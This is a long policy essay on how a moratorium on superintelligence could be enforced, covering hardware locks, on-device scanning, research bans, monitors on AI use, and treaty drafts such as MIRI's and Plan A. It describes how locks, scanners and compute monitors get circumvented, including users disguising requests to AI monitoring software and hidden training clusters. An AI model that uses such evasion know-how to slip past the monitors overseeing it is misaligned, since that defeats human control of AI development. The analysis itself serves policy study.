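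Nvidia has tried to limit one kind of computation on gaming cards. In February 2021 it released a card designed to detect mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and halve its speed, so that more of the cards would go to gamers. The following month Nvidia accidentally published a test driver that removed the limit. By May 2022 the mining company NiceHash was offering software that removed it from most cards that had it. People would also try to break a lock on AI training, and they might be prepared to spend much more.

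Hardware locks can sometimes last for years, as they did on Microsoft's Xbox One. Released in 2013, it resisted piracy for about a decade, partly because its processor had built-in security and partly because it had a mode in which hobbyists could legally run their own programs. A console maker can tolerate a few hacked machines because most customers will still pay for games, but a moratorium on superintelligence might fail if a single group broke the locks on enough cards.

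A lock on training would also have to be more selective than one on a console. Training consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, which games, physics simulations and finished AI models also do. The hardware can't block all such multiplication, so the authorities would have to approve programs one by one. That might satisfy people who only use a browser and a word processor, but tens of millions of programmers write and run new programs all day. Either they would get unlocked machines, which would exempt a large group with the relevant skills, or software development would need official permission.

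### Scanning on the device

Software could watch for signs of training and report them instead of blocking programs. The most studied example of this kind of monitoring is client-side scanning, in which a phone or computer checks its owner's files or messages before they are encrypted. In August 2021 Apple announced a system that would compare photos being uploaded to its cloud storage with fingerprints of known images of child sexual abuse. Apple's staff would review an account only after about 30 matches, and the company put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at one in a trillion per year. Within two weeks, outside researchers had extracted the fingerprinting software and produced two unrelated images with the same fingerprint. Apple postponed the system the next month and abandoned it in December 2022.

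In *Bugs in Our Pockets*, Abelson, Anderson and other prominent computer security researchers (2021) set out the general case against such systems. Because the scanner is on the user's own device, offenders can study it and learn what it misses. Other people can create harmless files that trigger it, either to frame someone or to overwhelm investigators. The scanner also gives hackers a new target, because it has access to private data. Above all, it searches everyone instead of just suspects, and whoever controls the list of forbidden items can add to it without the user seeing any change. Such additions are the usual route to mission creep, in which a surveillance power spreads from its original purpose to others.

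The European Union has argued about this since May 2022, when the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order messaging services to detect child abuse material, even in encrypted messages. The European Parliament adopted a position in November 2023 that excluded end-to-end encrypted messages. In November 2025 the member states' governments agreed on a version that dropped compulsory scanning but let companies scan voluntarily. The governments could not agree on compulsory scanning even for a crime that nearly everyone condemns. Supporters of a moratorium could answer that possible human extinction is a stronger reason to scan, but first they would have to persuade the public that the danger is real.

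Scanning for AI training would be less intrusive than Apple's system but harder to make accurate. It would not need to read messages or photos. Ordinary gaming cards provide the readings that Rahman and Tajdari use, so an updated driver could report only cards that had worked near full power for months. Most owners would never trigger a report, and a report would reveal little about an owner's private life. But Apple could look for exact copies of known images, and an illicit training run has no known original to match. The software would have to judge behaviour, so it would also flag people who render animations or lend their computers to Folding@home. It would work only if owners left it intact.

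Millions of people have agreed to run such software in order to play *Valorant*, a popular shooting game. The game requires a program called Vanguard, which starts with the computer and looks for cheating tools at the deepest level of the operating system. Vanguard makes cheating harder, but people still sell cheats. A similar monitor on every computer could also cause damage by accident. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. These were fewer than 1% of all Windows machines, but the crashes grounded flights and disrupted hospitals.

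### Could verified hardware replace watching people?

Some researchers hope that better hardware would make most of this surveillance unnecessary. A chip could keep a protected record of its computations and produce a signed statement that it had not exceeded the legal limit, without revealing anything else. If authorities could trust the statement, they would not need to know who owned the chip, what the owner wrote or whom the owner talked to. This would be one way to build the "provably beneficial surveillance" that Nielsen proposes.

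Parts of such a system exist for data centres. MIRI describes a design by Naci Cankaya and colleagues in which a device on every cable into and out of a facility records the data as hashes, short codes that change completely if the data changes. Inspectors receive only the hashes, but they can later ask the owner to resend some of the original data and check that it matches, so the owner cannot substitute a false account without being detected. The device would also make it much harder to smuggle out the results of a forbidden run.

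The technology is not ready even for large sites. Baker and colleagues expect that people could get around both the built-in features and the external devices until these have been substantially researched and tested, and they warn that governments may have to replace chips that are not secure enough. In a data centre, inspectors can at least guard the equipment and check the seals, but the owner of a home computer, whom the safeguards are meant to restrain, has years of unsupervised access to it.

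There is also an objection of principle. In a 2011 lecture, *The Coming War on General Computation*, the writer Cory Doctorow argued that nobody knows how to make a computer that runs every program except the ones somebody dislikes. The nearest thing is a computer with a built-in supervisor that its owner cannot see or remove. Someone else would then control people's machines, and much would depend on who that was. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the internet policy scholar Milton Mueller regards AI computing as "just distributed computing" and thinks that governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure, which he calls unrealistic at best. That goes too far while training needs thousands of specialised chips, since governments can watch those without touching other computers. Mueller's claim would be much more accurate if a gaming card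 were enough for training.

Old machines are the most practical difficulty. Suppose that 200 million capable gaming cards are in use when a government first requires locks on new ones, and that 15% of the remaining unlocked cards break or are scrapped each year. After 12 years, about 28 million would be left. In the earlier timetable, a single card of today's power would become dangerous at that point if the computation needed falls threefold a year. If it falls tenfold, the card would become dangerous after five or six years, with about 80 million still in use. A government could buy the old cards back or make them illegal, but finding the ones that people kept would mean searching homes. To avoid that, it would have to require the locks, and persuade the public to accept them, more than a decade before home computers became dangerous.

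## Studies of research: what watching researchers could achieve

Governments could try to keep home computers from becoming dangerous by slowing the research that makes AI training cheaper, instead of putting locks on the machines.

A fixed limit on chips protects less and less as training methods improve. If the computation needed to train an equally capable model falls to a third each year, the draft treaty's limit of 16 unmonitored H100-equivalents would have to drop to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues therefore propose to ban some research and monitor the work closest to it. The ban would cover better ways of training general-purpose models, training across many small sites, and faster AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. To enforce the ban, inspectors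 would have to find out what people are working on as well as count chips.

### How little equipment past discoveries took

If new methods came only from large data centres, chip controls would be enough to stop them. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, used the published record to check whether they do. He listed 36 pre-training improvements used in two of the best open models of 2024, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, or in their earlier versions. He chose methods that developers had used, regardless of how often other researchers cited them.

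For each method, Barnett used the paper that introduced it to estimate the combined speed of the chips and the total computation. He calculated the total by adding up the FLOP for every model the researchers trained for the paper, including those they trained only to see the effect of removing a component.

The transformer shows how small these numbers can be. Its inventors used one machine with eight P100 chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Their experiments took about 4×10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in 28 hours at 40% utilisation. Yet Ho and colleagues credit the transformer with nearly two years of ordinary progress.

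Nine of the 36 methods took almost no computation to develop, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and a short test is enough to check them. Some of these still need many chips at once. ZeRO, which splits the memory needed for training among many chips, was developed on hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

Barnett then counted how many of the methods researchers could have developed under legal limits on computing. A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half, as would a limit on total computation equal to what OpenAI's GPT-2 took to train in 2019 (around 10^21 FLOP). The sixteen chips that the draft treaty lets anyone own could do that much computation in two days, and the consumer card in the earlier timetable could do it in four months.

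Excluding the nine methods that needed almost no computation, the total computation used to develop a new method grew about 2.5-fold per year, and the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold. If those trends continued to 2028, a typical new method would take about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP, and a limit of sixteen chips would be a serious obstacle. But researchers tend to use whatever chips they have, and large companies had more of them each year, so the trend may reflect growing budgets more than an increase in what the research required. Barnett expects researchers under a strict limit would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner.

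#### Failed ideas and larger tests

These estimates cover only the experiments that researchers reported, and most failed ideas never appear in a paper. If researchers tried nine other methods for each successful one, and each used the same amount of compute, the total for a method at the GPT-2 level would rise to 10^22 FLOP. Sixteen H100s could still perform that in 18 days. Failures would have to be far more common, or use far more compute, to make this kind of research infeasible for a small group.

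A more serious omission is that Barnett often counts only the small experiments behind a method and leaves out later tests at larger scale. Many ideas that do well in small experiments do badly in large ones, so someone with eight chips might have invented half of the methods on his list without being able to tell which would improve a frontier model. This matters less for a group that plans to train on a rack, because it needs only methods that work on a rack and can test them there.

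Barnett also leaves out the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google, and everything that happens after pre-training. He suspects that experiments on those later stages may need less computation, which would make them even harder to stop by limiting chips.

### 28 ways to check on research

If researchers can make progress on equipment that nobody is likely to find, authorities have to watch for the research itself. Scher sorts his 28 possible measures into four groups by what they target. Some are not ready to use, and he expects that others may prove undesirable on closer study.

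Eight of them are meant to expose or discourage covert projects. If four former AI researchers set up a server in a rented workshop and invited a fifth to join, the fifth could report them through an anonymous channel for a reward, and police could use the report to apply for a search warrant. Scher models the reward scheme on that of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. The four may have no money for penalties, so governments would probably have to fund the rewards.

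Another twelve measures apply to known organisations, such as a company that has stopped developing AI but still runs its old models. In one, software scans all the code that the company's programmers write and alerts inspectors if it finds a new training algorithm, without showing them the rest of the code. The inspectors would need to know that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody could trick the software.

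Five more deal with chips that their owners have declared. A group that invented a better training method on a hidden server might want to rent a large cluster to make full use of the method. If inspectors compared the code for every large run with a list of known methods, they would notice the unfamiliar one. Scher considers this check especially valuable, although it cannot stop the group from training on the hidden server.

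The last three measures are meant to keep dangerous tools and knowledge from spreading. For example, authorities could ban training models that are good at AI research. Developers might have to keep code below 5% of the training text, and the finished model would have to score below a set level on tests of research skill. But nobody can yet prove that a model lacks an ability, and some models already do a good deal of research.

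### From rewards to stings

Scher orders the measures in each group by weighing their benefits against their drawbacks, including the loss of privacy. The table instead lists the main measures for watching people in order of intrusiveness, starting with the least intrusive. Warrants come before monitored work devices because police need a suspect to get a warrant, while device monitoring covers everyone in the organisation all day.

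| Measure | Precedent | What officials learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for whistleblowers | US securities law | What an informant decides to tell them | Few people know about a small project |
| Interviews | Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention | What a researcher admits to working on | People can lie |
| Search warrants | Ordinary criminal investigations | Almost everything in a suspect's home and files | Police need a suspect first |
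| Monitored work devices | Security software in companies and government | What employees do on their work computers | An offender can use another computer |
| Communications intelligence | Searches for secret weapons programmes | Private messages, payments and contacts | Research needs few chips and leaves few other signs |
| Stings | Drug and terrorism cases | How someone responds to an illegal offer | Officers may tempt people who would never have offended |

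Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against covert projects. A major advantage of rewarding whistleblowers is that officials do not have to watch anyone. If each person who knows about a project has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, as in the earlier example, a project known to five people has a 60% chance of staying secret for five years. If rewards, protection from retaliation and an offer of asylum raised the rate to 10%, that chance would fall to 7%. Both rates are guesses, but such a large drop would be a good reason to try generous rewards before anything more intrusive.

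Interviews would work better if officials could tell when someone was lying. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all their staff, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Suppose 30 out of 30,000 researchers are breaking the ban, and a test catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the others. It would flag 24 offenders and about 3,000 innocent people, or 125 innocent people for each offender. Scher thinks even a weak signal could prompt further investigation, but with so many innocent people flagged, that investigation would have to be very mild.

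Intelligence agencies have a harder task, because they may have to find projects that nobody has reported. They would first have to guess who might start one, then search messages, chip rentals and hiring for signs of it. Some offenders would reveal themselves by publishing their results, perhaps because they opposed the ban on principle. The International Atomic Energy Agency already studies open scientific literature for its nuclear inspections, and reading published AI papers would not invade anyone's privacy.

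### How many people would be on the list

The number of people to watch depends on which skills count as dangerous. Scher gives a range from thousands to tens of millions and considers tens of thousands a reasonable overall estimate. The draft treaty explains the range. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 contributors whom six AI developers had named in announcements and reports, then raised the figure to about 5,000 to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which do not give enough detail. Only a few hundred of these people may be critical. David Luan, who then ran an AI laboratory at Amazon, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget.

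The last two columns of the table are illustrative. They are based on the assumptions that a team of interviewers sees two people a day for 220 days a year and that the authorities wrongly suspect one person in a thousand each year.

| Who counts | People | Teams needed for yearly interviews | Innocent suspects per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff at leading AI companies | 5,000 | 11 | 5 |
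| A figure within Scher's "tens of thousands" | 30,000 | 68 | 30 |
| People who attend the top AI conferences | 70,000 | 160 | 70 |
| Employees of the main chip and hardware companies | 1 million | 2,300 | 1,000 |
| People with basic AI skills (low estimate) | 10 million | 23,000 | 10,000 |

Governments could manage the first three lists with a small international agency. The last one would require a workforce about the size of a large city's police force, and it would put a whole profession under suspicion. Scher and colleagues also propose tracking where former AI researchers work. Governments could do this in a friendly way, by helping them find decent jobs. From 1994, the International Science and Technology Center helped keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work. A decent job gives someone less reason to join a covert project, and gives officials an ordinary reason to stay in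 touch.

### How much time a research ban could buy

A ban on research could be useful even if some people broke it. Most researchers obey the law, investors would withdraw their money, and the threat of prison would deter many others. Scher expects a ban to reduce total effort on frontier AI research to about 1–10% of its previous level, though he calls this figure speculative and says it depends on how credible the enforcement is. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth of today's human researchers.

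In the earlier timetable, sixteen H100s needed a 5,000-fold improvement, which took 8 years at a threefold fall per year. If progress slows to a share p of that pace, the wait becomes

years = ln(5,000) / (p · ln 3)

The last column assumes that progress falls only with the square root of effort, so a tenth of the effort produces about a third of the progress. The simplest assumption is that it would produce a tenth of the progress, but researchers often duplicate each other's work, and the few who remained might concentrate on the best ideas.

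| Research effort that remains | Wait if progress falls in proportion | Wait if it falls with the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 years | 8 years |
| 10% | 78 years | 25 years |
| 1% | 775 years | 78 years |

Every case in which effort falls to 10% or less would outlast a 20-year moratorium. If Scher is even roughly right, a research ban would do more than any of the measures for finding racks, and governments might never have to monitor home computers.

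Better chips could undo much of this. If chips improved by 49% a year, a group with a fixed budget would close the gap in about 21 years, even if research on methods stopped completely. The ban on research into faster chips is therefore as important as the ban on research into better methods. It should also be easier to enforce, because few companies can make the chips.

A sudden discovery could also shorten the wait. Scher and colleagues worry that an approach to AI different from today's might need only a few people and ordinary hardware. Its inventor might never have worked for an AI company, in which case they would not be on any list of former employees.

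### Keeping the list short for decades

The working figure of tens of thousands describes the field today. During a long moratorium, the number of people with frontier experience might fall, because researchers would retire and nobody could lawfully gain the same experience. But the number who knew enough to cause trouble would probably rise, since universities would keep teaching the mathematics and the published methods would remain available.

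Officials would also find it hard to take names off the list. Someone who left the field in the second year might still be able to train a model in the fifteenth, and no official would want to explain why the agency had stopped checking on that person. If a list of 30,000 grew by 5% a year, it would hold about 80,000 names after 20 years and 130,000 after 30, which an agency could still manage. Monitoring would become much harder if consumer graphics cards became powerful enough for dangerous training, because the authorities would then have to consider anyone with basic skills.

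### When AI systems do the research

All these head counts assume that people do the research, which is becoming less true. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. It also describes a regular test in which Claude has to make a small model's training code run faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast, while a version of Claude from April 2026 made it about 52 times as fast.

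Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents the open research problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the starting point and the best possible result. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 worth of computing. People still chose the problem and decided how to score it, and the solution did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. But a small group could afford $18,000 and would not have had to recruit anyone to design the experiments.

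The figures have risen since then. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's new code by November. By August it was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development with only high-level human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The paper also cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic, with help from AI, is now probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

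OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares the working time of AI agents and people. In mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each day a person worked, and by November the figure was 5.7, according to Pistillo and colleagues. People still set the priorities and had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

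Automation weakens the argument for watching people, because having fewer researchers no longer means proportionally less research. If each remaining researcher could direct AI agents that did the work of nine colleagues, a 90% cut in staff would leave the total effort unchanged. Automation also weakens whistleblowing. With the generous rewards in the earlier example, a project known to five people had a 7% chance of staying secret for five years. If AI agents replaced four of those people, the chance would rise to 59%.

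#### From people to computers

According to Scher, most AI research now needs both experts and chips, but will need only chips once AI systems can do the experts' work. The data centres that stay open for inference would have by far the most chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that once models that cost as much to run as today's can match expert researchers, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of such researchers.

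Scher proposes monitoring permitted models with software that checks users' requests and the models' answers for forbidden research. AI companies already run similar checks, for example to catch people who want help with biological weapons. Adding AI research to the forbidden subjects would be fairly easy, but proving to foreign inspectors that the checks covered everything would be much harder. Users might also disguise their requests.

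Software would have to make nearly all the judgements. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and its staff read about 50 of them. A government agency could hire more readers, but it would also have more companies to watch.

A narrow ban might just move the work elsewhere. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted the use of its Astra model for security reasons. Within a week, the computing power used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to training on other models. Inspectors who shut down one line of research would have to monitor what the same chips were used for next.

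Scher argues that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than closely monitoring researchers. An AI agent has no home or family, so officials could record everything it did without following anyone home. Constitutional rights protect people rather than AI agents, and a ban on what people may study or publish also raises free speech questions. Much of the monitoring could take place in data centres whose owners had agreed to inspections.

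The argument is strongest for agents that work on their own for hours and weaker for ordinary chatbot conversations, because those requests are people's own words and may concern their health, marriage or politics. Inspectors could reduce the intrusion by having software read the conversations and pass on only those that seemed to involve AI research, but this would still be a search of everyone who used the service.

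None of these measures would detect a model running on hidden hardware. Scher notes that AI systems are trivial to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers, especially if they are small enough to run on consumer hardware. Running a model takes few chips, so he thinks checks on AI use would give high confidence only if they covered virtually every relevant cluster. A research ban could delay when small clusters become dangerous, but as AI takes over the research, enforcing the ban would come to depend on finding those clusters.

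## Treaty drafts and scenarios: how much monitoring, and for how long

Anyone who drafts a moratorium has to choose the smallest cluster that inspectors will look for and guess how many years that threshold will work. MIRI's draft treaty would stop AI from advancing, exempt small sets of chips and, if necessary, last for decades. *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, presents a scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China let AI advance slowly in data centres that both can inspect, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

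### What the treaty drafts leave alone

The draft treaty would ban most training runs above 10^24 FLOP and, according to MIRI, further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same figures in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, in their book's online supplement, and they count any training of a model older than the treaty as further training. The lower limit would therefore apply to every model already downloaded. Some of those models took more computation to train than the treaty would allow for a new one. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4×10^24 FLOP and gpt-oss-120B at about 5×10^24.

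Both drafts exempt clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents from inspection. That is roughly the size of a well-funded university laboratory's cluster, and MIRI chose it to keep most household and personal computing out of the treaty. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares call a limit of 8 clearly safe, though they think 16 is probably still safe for some time. Under their draft, governments would have 120 days to find all larger clusters and move them into declared facilities.

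Owners of exempt chips would still face some scrutiny. MIRI wants an international agency to track and approve sales of advanced AI chips, and the companion draft requires "reasonable efforts" to notice when someone collects more than sixteen of them. Dealers would probably have to report even single-chip sales, even if no inspector ever visited the buyers.

In the companion draft, chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work on the same job. The last clause makes it illegal to train one model on ten racks in ten towns over ordinary internet connections, but inspectors would still have no reliable way to find such an arrangement.

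### When the exemption would run out

Scher and colleagues want to restrict research so that governments never have to monitor home computers. How long home computers can remain exempt therefore depends on how well the research restrictions work.

Suppose sixteen chips is exactly the right limit when the treaty starts and has to shrink as training methods improve. If p is again the share of the present pace of progress that remains under a ban, the limit shrinks by a factor of F after

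years = ln(F) / (p · ln 3)

F is 16 when the limit reaches a single H100, and 64 when it reaches the consumer card in the earlier timetable, which runs at a quarter of an H100's speed.

| Research effort that remains | Limit reaches one H100 | Limit reaches one consumer card |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 to 3 years | 4 years |
| 10%, if progress falls with the square root of effort | 8 years | 12 years |
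| 10%, if progress falls in proportion | 25 years | 38 years |
| 1%, if progress falls with the square root of effort | 25 years | 38 years |
| 1%, if progress falls in proportion | about 250 years | about 380 years |

In the second row, a 20-year halt would require monitoring homes after 12 years, even with nine-tenths of all research stopped. In the last three rows, it would never require this. The dates are too early if the sixteen-chip limit leaves a safety margin, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. A tenfold margin would add 2 years in the first row, nearly 7 in the second and 21 in the third.

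Somebody would have to lower the limit over time. In Scher and colleagues' draft, a technical agency updates it, and the United States and China can each veto the change. In the companion draft, a majority of a 15-member council decides. Under both drafts, the agency's head can change the limits immediately in an emergency, for up to thirty days. This power would help if someone published a much better training method, but a sudden cut from sixteen chips to two would give inspectors thousands of new sites to visit.

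### A shorter delay that lets AI advance

Plan A postpones this problem by focusing on large sites. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of its text but is not listed as an author, explains the deal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace most of the existing ones, and move them into licensed data centres where each side's auditors can monitor the other. Plan A projects that this tracing will locate 98.5% of existing chips. Companies then train better models under a ceiling that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work out how to make a superintelligence safe.

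Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argued in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that monitoring can ignore small owners. He said big companies' data centres hold about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress, so nobody has to track down laptops or a start-up's server. The first monitoring equipment would, he said, cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. Bostrom's wearable cameras would cost more than a hundred times as much every year as that first equipment.

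Plan A can tolerate some hidden chips because the lawful projects keep advancing. A hidden project would have to overtake them, and governments could adjust their pace to stay ahead. Under a complete halt, no lawful project would be advancing, so a hidden project would still finish first even if it took thirty years. Kokotajlo gives this as one reason for preferring Plan A to a shutdown. He adds that a hidden project would probably steal methods from the lawful ones, so governments could not stay ahead simply by speeding those up.

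### How strong a hidden project could be

In the scenario's branch about cheating, China builds a secret data centre with about 500,000 H100-equivalents under a hydroelectric power station. The world has around 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and about half of those are used for AI research.

For a crude estimate of what that difference means, suppose the open projects, with 100 million H100-equivalents, were one year from superintelligence. The table shows how long others would need for the same work, under different assumptions about how strongly progress depends on computing power.

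| Hidden project | H100-equivalents | If progress falls in proportion | If progress falls with the square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the chips that inspectors miss (1.5%) | 3 million | 33 years | 6 years |
| The secret data centre | 500,000 | 200 years | 14 years |
| One rack | 16 | 6 million years | 2,500 years |

Alexander reports that the authors expect a project with all the missing chips to need somewhat more than a decade, between the two figures in the first row. The AI Futures Project gives a covert project in the scenario less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough. A reader objected that China might cheat anyway, since it would benefit from an agreement that slowed America down even if the secret project failed.

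The last row extrapolates a simple rule very far, but it suggests that a small group could not invent superintelligence by itself. Such a group would depend on methods that other people, or AI systems in large data centres, had already discovered.

Kokotajlo uses the link between chips and speed to answer people who think hidden projects make any deal pointless. If a tiny hidden project could succeed in two years, the open projects would succeed within months without a deal, so the fear of hidden projects is an even stronger reason to want a deal. This argument works well for comparing Plan A with an open race, but it helps less in judging a halt of several decades, where only the hidden project's own speed matters. Kokotajlo thinks leftover chips pose little threat for a couple of years but could do "all sorts of things" over decades.

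Writing a plan out year by year can show whether its parts fit together, roughly what they cost and which assumptions matter most. It cannot show that inspectors would find 98.5% of the chips, because that figure is the authors' own estimate. Friedman makes a similar complaint about the politics in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on.

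Even if the estimate is right, it describes success against a rival state. If private owners held the missing 3 million H100-equivalents instead, that hardware would fill 187,500 racks, each with sixteen H100-equivalents.

### When a university's chips are enough

Those racks would matter once a small cluster could train a dangerous AI. Alexander expects deals between distrustful states to become impossible when academic-grade hardware is enough, because "anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers". He thinks some cheap measures could delay that moment, but preventing it entirely might require measures that look authoritarian or a general economic slowdown, so he would rather finish within a decade or two.

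MIRI's draft already exempts clusters as large as a good university's, so it would be in trouble at the same point. In the earlier timetable, which starts from today's methods, a rack becomes dangerous in about 2034 if the computation needed falls threefold a year, and in about 2047 if it falls 1.5-fold. Plan A's target of 2040 is between those dates, so Plan A would also need to slow research, though not by as much as a thirty-year halt would need to.

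The plan does this by holding back new algorithms while letting the number of chips grow. Governments can destroy chips if the deal collapses, but they cannot take back a published method. Tom Davidson, a researcher who has criticised the plan, suggests the reverse, with no new data centres but freer work on algorithms, so that a collapse would not release a huge stock of new chips. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative. It looks worse for policing small-scale illicit training, because each improvement that leaked out would bring closer the date when a rack is enough.

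How much monitoring is needed, and for how long, may depend on how much a shortage of chips slows research. In an online discussion of *AI 2040*, someone who had worked on the scenario for months estimated that heavily restricting the chip supply could often gain 15 to 30 years on its own, even if work on algorithms continued.

Plan A also calls for research centres to publish their architectures and training methods, so that outsiders can spot dangerous work quickly. A commenter in the same discussion fears that researchers who share ideas freely will eventually publish a method efficient enough for modest hardware. The commenter would restrict advanced knowledge to people with security clearances and punish those who spread it. A co-author of the scenario replied that such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to them if they had enough political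 support and someone found a way to reduce that harm.

Small groups would gain the most from publication because they mostly have to rely on what they can read, whereas a government can send spies into a secret laboratory.

### Watching what people ask AI to do

Plan A places fewer demands than MIRI's draft on people who own a few chips, but more on people who use AI. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by the mid-2030s, and most of the work is done by AI running in data centres that governments can inspect.

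*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, warns that taps on the optical cables would let governments read nearly everything passing through these systems. It says the plan limits consumer services that promise to store nothing to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. Another 100 million could run services that keep a random part of the record, and up to 100 billion could run services with no such promise. If the world used all three allowances, about a millionth of the computing power would be fully private. The plan also bans new advanced models that people could download and run at home, so people could not avoid the monitored services.

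Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that customers' conversations would stay private. In a reply to the review, he wrote that the plan would still work with a much larger private share and without the ban on downloads. He also acknowledged that the two governments could adopt Plan A and then drop the privacy rules.

Scher and colleagues would avoid much of this by stopping sooner. As long as nobody has trained a dangerous model, inspectors mainly need to know whether a chip is training a model or running one, and they can often tell without reading anyone's conversations. This advantage shrinks as the permitted models get better at research. Scher's catalogue of measures includes software that checks whether requests involve forbidden AI research, and those checks would become harder to do without as the permitted models became more useful to an illicit group.

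### Would governments keep a deal that long?

The precedents Alexander cites are not encouraging. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but the last of them broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has done better: it has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties. But as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and built them too. The world has survived those failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a single superintelligence built outside an AI treaty would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

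According to Friedman, Plan A puts the chance that its agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. If the risk stayed the same every year, at a little over 6%, the agreement would have a 27% chance of lasting 20 years intact and a 14% chance of lasting 30. The yearly risk may fall as the agreement ages, because governments get used to it and inspectors gain experience. Still, a 30-year agreement has to survive many more elections, wars and changes of leader than a 10-year one.

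Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks governments may have better reasons to cooperate than people often assume. In his simplified example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Racing makes sense if the rival is racing, but if the rival waits, racing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, so the country may do better to wait too.

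A government that believed those numbers would have little desire to cheat, and inspectors would mainly need to reassure it that the other side was complying. But Carlsmith notes that someone who doubts the danger may rush ahead whatever anyone else does. Two governments might come to agree about the risk, but thousands of groups with one server rack each are much less likely to.

Both plans prepare for the deal breaking down. Under MIRI's draft, a country must give 12 months' notice before it leaves, and the others can use that time to make sure it does not keep the means to build superintelligence. Plan A gives each country a way to destroy the other's new data centres. For example, the chips might stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. Thieves and smugglers would have little use for such chips, but the millions of chips made before the deal would keep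 working without a code.

### How the monitoring would end

Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect monitoring to work indefinitely. "Some other off-ramp will be needed," they write in *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, another page of their supplement. With enough time, researchers would probably find much more efficient methods, or somebody would get around the ban. They guess that holding AI at its present level forever would take "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities", which they would not want even if it were possible. They propose using biotechnology to make people much more intelligent, so that future researchers could build a safe superintelligence at the first attempt.

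This would be slow if it depended on children not yet born. If the technology were ready after five years and the first enhanced children began research at 25, the halt would have to last 30 years before they contributed anything. By the formula above, a halt that long could leave home computers alone only if progress in training methods slowed to about an eighth of its present pace or the limit of sixteen chips has a margin. One Plan A author also worries that the enhanced people might race to build superintelligence themselves and, being smarter, do it faster.

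Scher and colleagues set no date for lifting the restrictions, but suggest doing so once alignment researchers have succeeded repeatedly over several years, experts agree on which methods would work for a superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse are in place. A single project under global monitoring could then proceed cautiously. They also admit that leaders may have to weigh the danger of a hidden project against the danger of cancelling the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Unreliable detection could therefore end a halt early even if nobody was cheating, because leaders would have to act on suspicion.

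In Plan A, governments around 2040 give the final say over the most dangerous decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons, to AI systems they have good reason to trust. They can extend the pause if the alignment problem is still unsolved, but every extra year gives hidden projects more time. Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments follow the plan.

Carlsmith argues that even a limited or temporary slowdown could significantly improve safety. He also warns that a shutdown of nearly all AI work may leave too little room for the alignment research it is supposed to make time for. If he is right, controls on large data centres could be worth having even if they failed after ten or fifteen years, provided researchers used the time well.

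| Proposal | Smallest thing watched | People watched | Expected duration | Exit |
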